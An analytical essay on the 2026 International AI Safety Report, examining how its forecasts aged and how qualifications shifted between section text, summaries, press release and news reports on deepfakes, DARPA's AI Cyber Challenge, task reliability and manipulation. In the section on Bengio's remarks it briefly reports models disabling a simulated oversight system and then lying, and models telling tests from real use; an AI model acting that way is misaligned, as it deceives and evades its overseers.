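
The forecasts here are not independent. The FrontierMath estimates for 2027 and 2030 concern the same test, so one unexpected jump in ability can push scores above both. Better reasoning may also improve AI's mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's check of forecasts for 2025 also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Several misses may therefore reflect one mistaken belief about the pace of AI.

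Checking forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. In 2026, a score of 87% can show that a forecast of 55% by the end of 2027 was too low, but no score could show that it was too high, because scores could still rise before the deadline. An early check of many forecasts will therefore find some underestimates but no overestimates, even if the forecasters were well calibrated.

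The time-horizon extrapolation gives no probabilities, so its calibration can't be assessed. If Bengio and colleagues had given a range, such as a horizon of one to two hours in May 2026 with 80% confidence, the forecast would have clearly missed. With only a trend line, readers can measure the error but can't tell whether it would have surprised the writers.

The comparisons are still useful. The experts' estimates for 2027 and 2030 were much closer to the new FrontierMath scores than the public's. The faster growth in time horizons is also a good reason to stop treating seven months as the default doubling time, although nine months of data on a revised set of tasks can't establish a new one.

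The forecasters can revise their estimates when such results arrive, but the estimates in the 2026 Report remain those from 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later survey in which the panel made new predictions about AI's impact on society by 2040 and about METR's time horizon.

### What a cut-off date does to a grade

Any judgment about the strength of evidence depends on when the assessors stopped reading. In a note on OpenAI's o3, added to the front of the 2025 Report after it was written, Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI capabilities had since advanced. He also said there was no evidence yet of o3's real-world effects.

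The note was honest, but it left readers to work out for themselves how it changed the chapters. The section on biological weapons, for example, discussed o1, so readers had to remember the note and guess how much o3's better scores in science and programming mattered for weapons.

Some of the evidence in the 2026 Report was considerably older than its December 2025 cut-off. For example, the 30-minute time horizon dates from August 2025. If it had followed the Report's trend, it would have grown to about 54 minutes by publication.

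The FrontierMath forecasts had a similar problem. When the panel made them, the best known score was 19%. It had risen to 29% by August 2025, half a year before the Report came out. The Report doesn't mention the 19% baseline, though a forecaster who knew the newer score might have given a higher estimate.

The two Key Updates reduced the delay for some subjects. The October 2025 update reported that recent progress came mainly from new training methods and letting models use more computing power while answering, rather than larger models alone. It also covered the safeguards developers had added against biological misuse, so OpenAI's "medium" rating for o1 was no longer the most serious warning of this kind.

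The November update covered what developers were doing about the risks and reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The list of key developments at the start of the 2026 Report includes these findings from both updates, so officials who read the updates learned of them two to four months sooner.

The two updates were separate documents that left the text of the 2025 Report unchanged, so anyone who opened the full edition in December 2025 would still have read January's assessment. The updates also covered only some subjects. If they didn't mention a claim, readers couldn't tell whether the writers had checked it and found it still correct or hadn't checked it.

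### Which claims age fastest

Bengio and colleagues warn readers that the evidence will go out of date. They give the cut-off date in the introduction, and in the section on current capabilities they describe reviews such as their own as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Each section also lists recent developments and gaps in the evidence. But they don't label which claims readers should check again after six months and which should last for years.

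Readers can partly tell from a claim's form how likely it is to go out of date. Statements that AI can't do something, or that an event hasn't happened, are the most fragile because one counterexample can overturn them. The Report's statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack held for less than six months. Its judgment that AI agents can't reliably carry out long tasks is the same kind of claim.

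Statements about records, such as the highest score on a test or the longest task an agent can complete, also go out of date quickly, usually by becoming underestimates. But if the test turns out to be faulty, as FrontierMath did, even the old score may need correcting.

Statements that AI can do something tend to stay current. If a model could write working computer code in 2025, later models almost certainly can too. Claims about slow social effects also tend to stay current, because better evidence takes years to collect. The finding that there are few long-term studies of AI companion users will probably still be true in 2027.

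Forecasts for 2030 can be among the first claims to need revision, even though their deadline is far away. In one of the four OECD scenarios, for example, progress stalls and AI's abilities stay largely the same after 2025. The results from mathematics and software already make a stall that began at the end of 2025 look very unlikely. Progress could still stall in 2027, but at a higher level of ability than the scenario describes, so an official using it for a stress test would now have to rewrite it.

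The Report could help readers by stating what new evidence would change a claim. It already recommends watching performance on real-world tasks, the rate of algorithmic innovation and the appearance of new kinds of ability, but doesn't connect these indicators to particular findings. The extrapolation to 2030, for example, could carry a note that readers should recalculate it if the time horizon passes two hours before the middle of 2026. The trend used in the extrapolation would put it at only about 85 minutes by then. With that note, an official who saw METR's figure in May would have known that the extrapolation needed revision.

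## What happens to qualifications in summaries and news reports

The 2026 Report is 220 pages long, and many of its intended readers will see only a summary or a news article. A warning that a figure comes from one old study helps these readers only if the summary or article includes it.

### The layers of the 2026 Report

The section text gives the fullest account of the evidence, with numbered references to the studies. Each section opens with a "Key information" box that condenses it into a few bullet points. The Report begins with a one-page list of key developments and a three-page Executive Summary, and there is a separate Extended Summary for Policymakers. The boxes and both summaries have no references, so anyone who wants to check a number in them has to find the matching sentence in the section text.

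The press release reduces all this to six highlights. Journalists can draw on any of these texts, and the Report's writers don't control what they choose.

A claim can change in three ways as it moves between layers. An omission leaves out the claim or a qualification. Strengthening makes the claim sound more certain, more general or more recent than the evidence allows. An error makes it false. These can overlap, because leaving out a single word can make a true sentence false.

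The table tracks four claims. Some are interesting because their wording changes, so the four are not a random sample and can't show how often qualifications disappear across the Report.

| Claim | Section text | Box or list of key developments | Executive Summary | Press release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pornographic deepfakes | 96% of videos; "One study estimated" | 96%; "Studies show" | no figure; data on prevalence "remains limited" | no figure |
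| DARPA contest | one system found 77% of flaws "introduced by the competition organisers" | 77% "in real software"; top 5% of teams | 77% "present in real software" | top 5% only |
| Programming tasks | 20–30 minutes at 80% success; 2.5 hours at 50% | "reliably"; about half an hour | no task length | "multiple hours"; no success rate |
| Manipulation | "limited systematic evidence" that it is widespread or effective | real-world evidence "remains limited" | real-world use "not yet widespread" | not mentioned |

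### An old estimate about deepfakes

In the section on AI-generated content, Bengio and colleagues write that one study "estimated" that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. In the box, they write that "Studies show" this, which presents one study's estimate as a finding from several.

The cited source is *The State of Deepfakes*, a 2019 report that Henry Ajder and three co-authors wrote for Deeptrace, a company that developed deepfake detection. The estimate was about six years old when the International AI Safety Report came out. It also predates every image generator in the Safety Report's illustration of how quickly AI-generated pictures have improved, which begins with a model from March 2022. The section text and the box both present the estimate in the present tense without giving its year.

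The share could easily have changed since then. Suppose there were 100 deepfake videos in 2019, 96 of them pornographic. If the pornographic videos have since increased tenfold and the others a hundredfold, there are now 960 pornographic videos and 400 others, and the pornographic share has fallen to about 71%. The percentage would look less alarming even though the abuse was ten times as common.

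The plural in the box may have an innocent explanation. In the section text, the sentence also gives two more findings, on how many UK adults have seen such images and on how many "nudify" apps target women. It reads as if all three findings came from "one study", but each has its own reference. Whoever wrote the box may have changed "one study" to "studies" for this reason, and accidentally made the 96% figure look better supported than it is.

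The Executive Summary omits the 96% figure and says that systematic data on the prevalence of such harms is limited. The omission does no harm and arguably leaves readers better informed than the box does. The press release also omits the figure but reports that 19 of 20 popular nudify apps specialise in undressing women. It credits this to "one study" and is more precise than the section text, which says only "the vast majority".

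### Seven finalists become one agent

The most serious mistake concerns the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held for AI systems that find and fix software flaws. In the section text, Bengio and colleagues write that one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had introduced.

The contest's results don't support this. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems found 54 different planted flaws in total. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that this was 77% of the 70 planted flaws. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research supported one of the finalists, also says the seven systems found 77% "collectively".

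The percentage is also out of date. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws but later corrected the number to 63, which raises the finalists' joint result to 86%. The Report therefore understates that result, and it also credits it to only one of the finalists.

A joint result is weak evidence about any single system. The seven finalists could have found anywhere from about eight of the 63 flaws each on average (12%), if no two found the same flaw, to 54 each, if they all found the same ones. The Report cites DARPA's announcement together with a paper about Atlantis, the winning system, which may be how the joint figure came to be attributed to one system.

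The Executive Summary adds a second error by describing the flaws that the organisers introduced as "present in real software". The software was real, but Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, an analysis of the contest, that the organisers made most of the flaws by hand, inspired by past ones, so that the AI models would not have seen them in training.

The organisers could calculate a percentage because they knew how many flaws they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws the software already contained. The finalists found 18 of those, which would be 18% if there were 100 and 1.8% if there were 1,000.

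The box's third problem is its claim that finding 77% of the flaws placed the agent "in the top 5% of over 400 (mostly human) teams". This ranking can't come from DARPA's contest, which had 42 entrants and seven finalists, all competing with systems that worked without human help. It presumably comes from another competition, but the box doesn't name one or cite anything. A possible source is a 2025 paper by Petrov and Volkov, listed in the Report's references, on testing AI's hacking skills in open competitions.

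The press release gives only the ranking, without the 77%. If the ranking is correct, the press release is the only one of the four versions without an error, and it is also the shortest.

The box and the Executive Summary refer only to "an AI agent", an important omission because the section text explains that the systems had conventional security tools. According to Zhang and colleagues, all seven finalists ran several fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. One finalist's system, BugBuster, found flaws mainly through such traditional methods and used language models only in supporting roles.

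The Executive Summary also uses the result to illustrate the risk of cyberattacks. The result belongs in a section on cyberattacks because finding flaws helps attackers too, but the contest was about defence. A team could earn up to six points for repairing a flaw and at most two for proving it existed. The finalists repaired 43 of the 54 planted flaws they found, which the Executive Summary does not mention.

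Percentages like these are easy to get wrong. In one passage of its announcement, DARPA says the teams patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 43, which is 68% of the 63 planted flaws but about 80% of the 54 they found.

### What "reliably" means

In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. "Reliably" means 80% of the time. They give that success rate in the section on future capabilities, in a passage on difficult tests, for tasks that take 20 to 30 minutes.

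Few people would call a colleague reliable if they failed at one in five half-hour jobs. Whether an 80% success rate is good enough depends on how easily someone can spot the failures.

Suppose an agent does 100 such jobs, which would take a company's programmers 50 hours, and gets 20 wrong. If checking each job takes 5 minutes and redoing a failed one takes half an hour, the programmers need about 18 hours, a large saving. If checking takes 25 minutes, they need almost 52 hours and would have been better off without the agent. Readers can't do this calculation if they see only the word "reliably" and not the 80% figure.

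In its press release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes the same kind of progress without giving a success rate, saying that AI systems became able to complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". That wording is consistent with the section's other figure, 2.5 hours at 50% success. The same models succeed less than a quarter of the time on four-hour tasks.

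"Half an hour" and "multiple hours" can both describe the tasks that the best systems of 2025 could complete, the first at an 80% success rate and the second at 50%. Both descriptions come with the warning that AI still fails at some simple tasks. The press release gave the longer task length but left out the lower success rate, which strengthens the claim, because a system that succeeds half the time is much less useful than one that succeeds four times out of five.

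### A qualification that survives, with a change

The Report qualifies its claims about manipulation more consistently. Bengio and colleagues say in the section text, the box and the Executive Summary that the evidence of AI's persuasiveness comes from experiments, so a reader of any of these would know that the results don't establish that AI can persuade voters in a real election.

However, the qualification about real-world use changes in the Executive Summary. The International AI Safety Report says in the section text that there is "limited systematic evidence" that AI manipulation is widespread, but in the Executive Summary it says that such use is "not yet widespread". The first wording leaves open the possibility that manipulation is common and researchers have failed to detect it, which the second rules out.

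The phrase "documented but not yet widespread" already appears in the heading above the more careful passage, so the change doesn't begin in the Executive Summary. Anyone who skims the section will get the stronger version too.

The stronger wording is reassuring, and the comparison with people also becomes weaker. In the box, AI systems are often "at least as effective" as people without special expertise, while in the Executive Summary, AI-generated content "can be as effective" as human-written content. Someone trying to exaggerate the danger would be unlikely to make either change.

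The press release doesn't mention manipulation. It has only six highlights, so it had to leave something out, and omitting a risk at least doesn't give readers false information about it.

### The press release and Bengio's remarks

The rest of the press release is also uneven. On biological weapons, it keeps the word "meaningfully", which the Executive Summary drops. It is less careful on deepfakes, saying that incidents "are on the rise", where Bengio and colleagues write that the number of "reported" incidents is rising. The omission matters because more attention can lead to more reports even if the number of incidents stays the same.

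In the press release, Bengio refers to "significant leaps" in both AI's capabilities and its "potential risks". Test scores can show a leap in capabilities, but the Report has no comparable measure of potential risk, so that part of the statement is his judgment.

Bengio went further in an interview with Transformer, saying that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year". Transformer's examples are deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Bengio added that "we're starting to see empirical evidence", which is fair.

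"Only theoretical" is too strong, at least for deception. The study in which models made false statements after disabling a simulated oversight system dates from 2024, before the first full edition. On situational awareness, Bengio and colleagues write that it has become "more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use, which implies that some models could already do so. It would have been more accurate to say that the evidence had grown since the previous edition.

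Transformer's opening sentence turned Bengio's remark to a journalist into a message that risks "once considered fantastical are quickly becoming reality". People choose their words less carefully in interviews than in scientific reports. The empirical evidence was mostly of worrying behaviour in tests, which made the concerns more credible but didn't show that the feared harm had begun.

### Three news reports

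Transformer's article also changes the Report's wording on biological weapons. The Report says that advances in AI's scientific abilities have heightened "concerns" about misuse, whereas Transformer says that they have heightened the "threat". Concern can grow because tests fail to rule out a danger, even if the danger hasn't changed. The article is more careful about the 2025 espionage campaign, which it says was "allegedly" the work of a Chinese state-sponsored group.

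Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) describes AI's overall trajectory as "deeply uncertain" in its opening sentence. It quotes the warning that test results alone can't reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and includes a passage on gaps in the evidence. It says that current systems are not capable of causing a loss of control, but that there is too little evidence to tell when that might change. The article conveys the limits of the evidence better than the press release does.

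The article nevertheless contains errors. It lists the environment among the 2026 Report's subjects, but the Report no longer covers it. It also says that a clinician's ability to detect tumours without AI fell "by 6%" after the introduction of AI support.

The study Computer Weekly describes appears to be the Polish study of bowel examinations. The rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate, so the article makes the decline sound less than a third as large as it was. It also omits that the study was observational.

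BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, preserves the Report's caution about the future of AI almost word for word in *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. The article quotes the statement that the pace of progress is "hard to predict" and lists a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as plausible.

It is less cautious about crime, describing a rise in AI-powered fraud, scams and cyberattacks as "clear" from the Report. For cyberattacks, the Report's list of key developments says that "more evidence has emerged" of AI being used this way, which better detection could partly explain. The rise is plausible, and other passages in the Report support it, but the evidence is not strong enough to call it "clear".

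BetaKit makes an outright error about biological weapons. It says that developers have added safeguards and that, according to the Report, it is hard to tell how far "this" will constrain bad actors. In the Executive Summary, the doubt is about material barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining equipment and ingredients. The mistake is understandable because the sentence about barriers comes directly after the one about safeguards. It still matters, because an official who doubts the safeguards might demand better filters, while one who doubts the material barriers might tighten controls on laboratory supplies.

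BetaKit also reports that the countries and organisations that nominated the advisory panel back the Report, whereas the press release says only that the panel itself "backed" it. Many readers will take BetaKit's wording to mean that governments endorsed the findings.

The articles further removed from the section text are not reliably less accurate. Computer Weekly conveys the uncertainty better than the press release does, and the Report itself contains a mistake about DARPA's contest that the press release avoids.

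### How much brevity explains

The Executive Summary reduces about 220 pages to three, so it has to leave out some qualifications. If it kept them all, readers would struggle to notice the important ones. For example, few ministers need to know that each of DARPA's finalists had $85,000 of computing power, or which tools they used.

But brevity explains the omissions much better than it explains the strengthened claims and the errors, because correcting three of those would add only five words in total. "A 2019 study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic" is two words longer than the sentence in the box. Writing in the Executive Summary that "seven AI systems together identified 86% of the vulnerabilities planted in real software" would add one word, and replacing "reliably" with "with 80% success" would add two.

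A reasonable test for a qualification is whether a reader might decide differently without it. Suppose a health ministry is considering an AI tool that looks for flaws in hospital software. If officials believe that one AI agent finds 77% of the flaws in real software, they may expect a single tool to miss only about a quarter. In fact, seven systems together found 77% of the flaws that had been planted in the software, and nobody knows what share of the existing flaws they found. Leaving out "seven", "together" or "planted" could therefore change the ministry's decision.

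By the same test, the Executive Summary loses little by omitting the length of programming tasks. Readers still learn that AI is improving quickly but struggles to recover from errors in longer work, and they don't see a misleading number.

The boxes could repeat the reference numbers from the section text without adding any words. Anyone who looked up the 96% figure would then see that it dates from 2019, and the writers would have had to find a source for the top 5% ranking before linking it to DARPA's contest.
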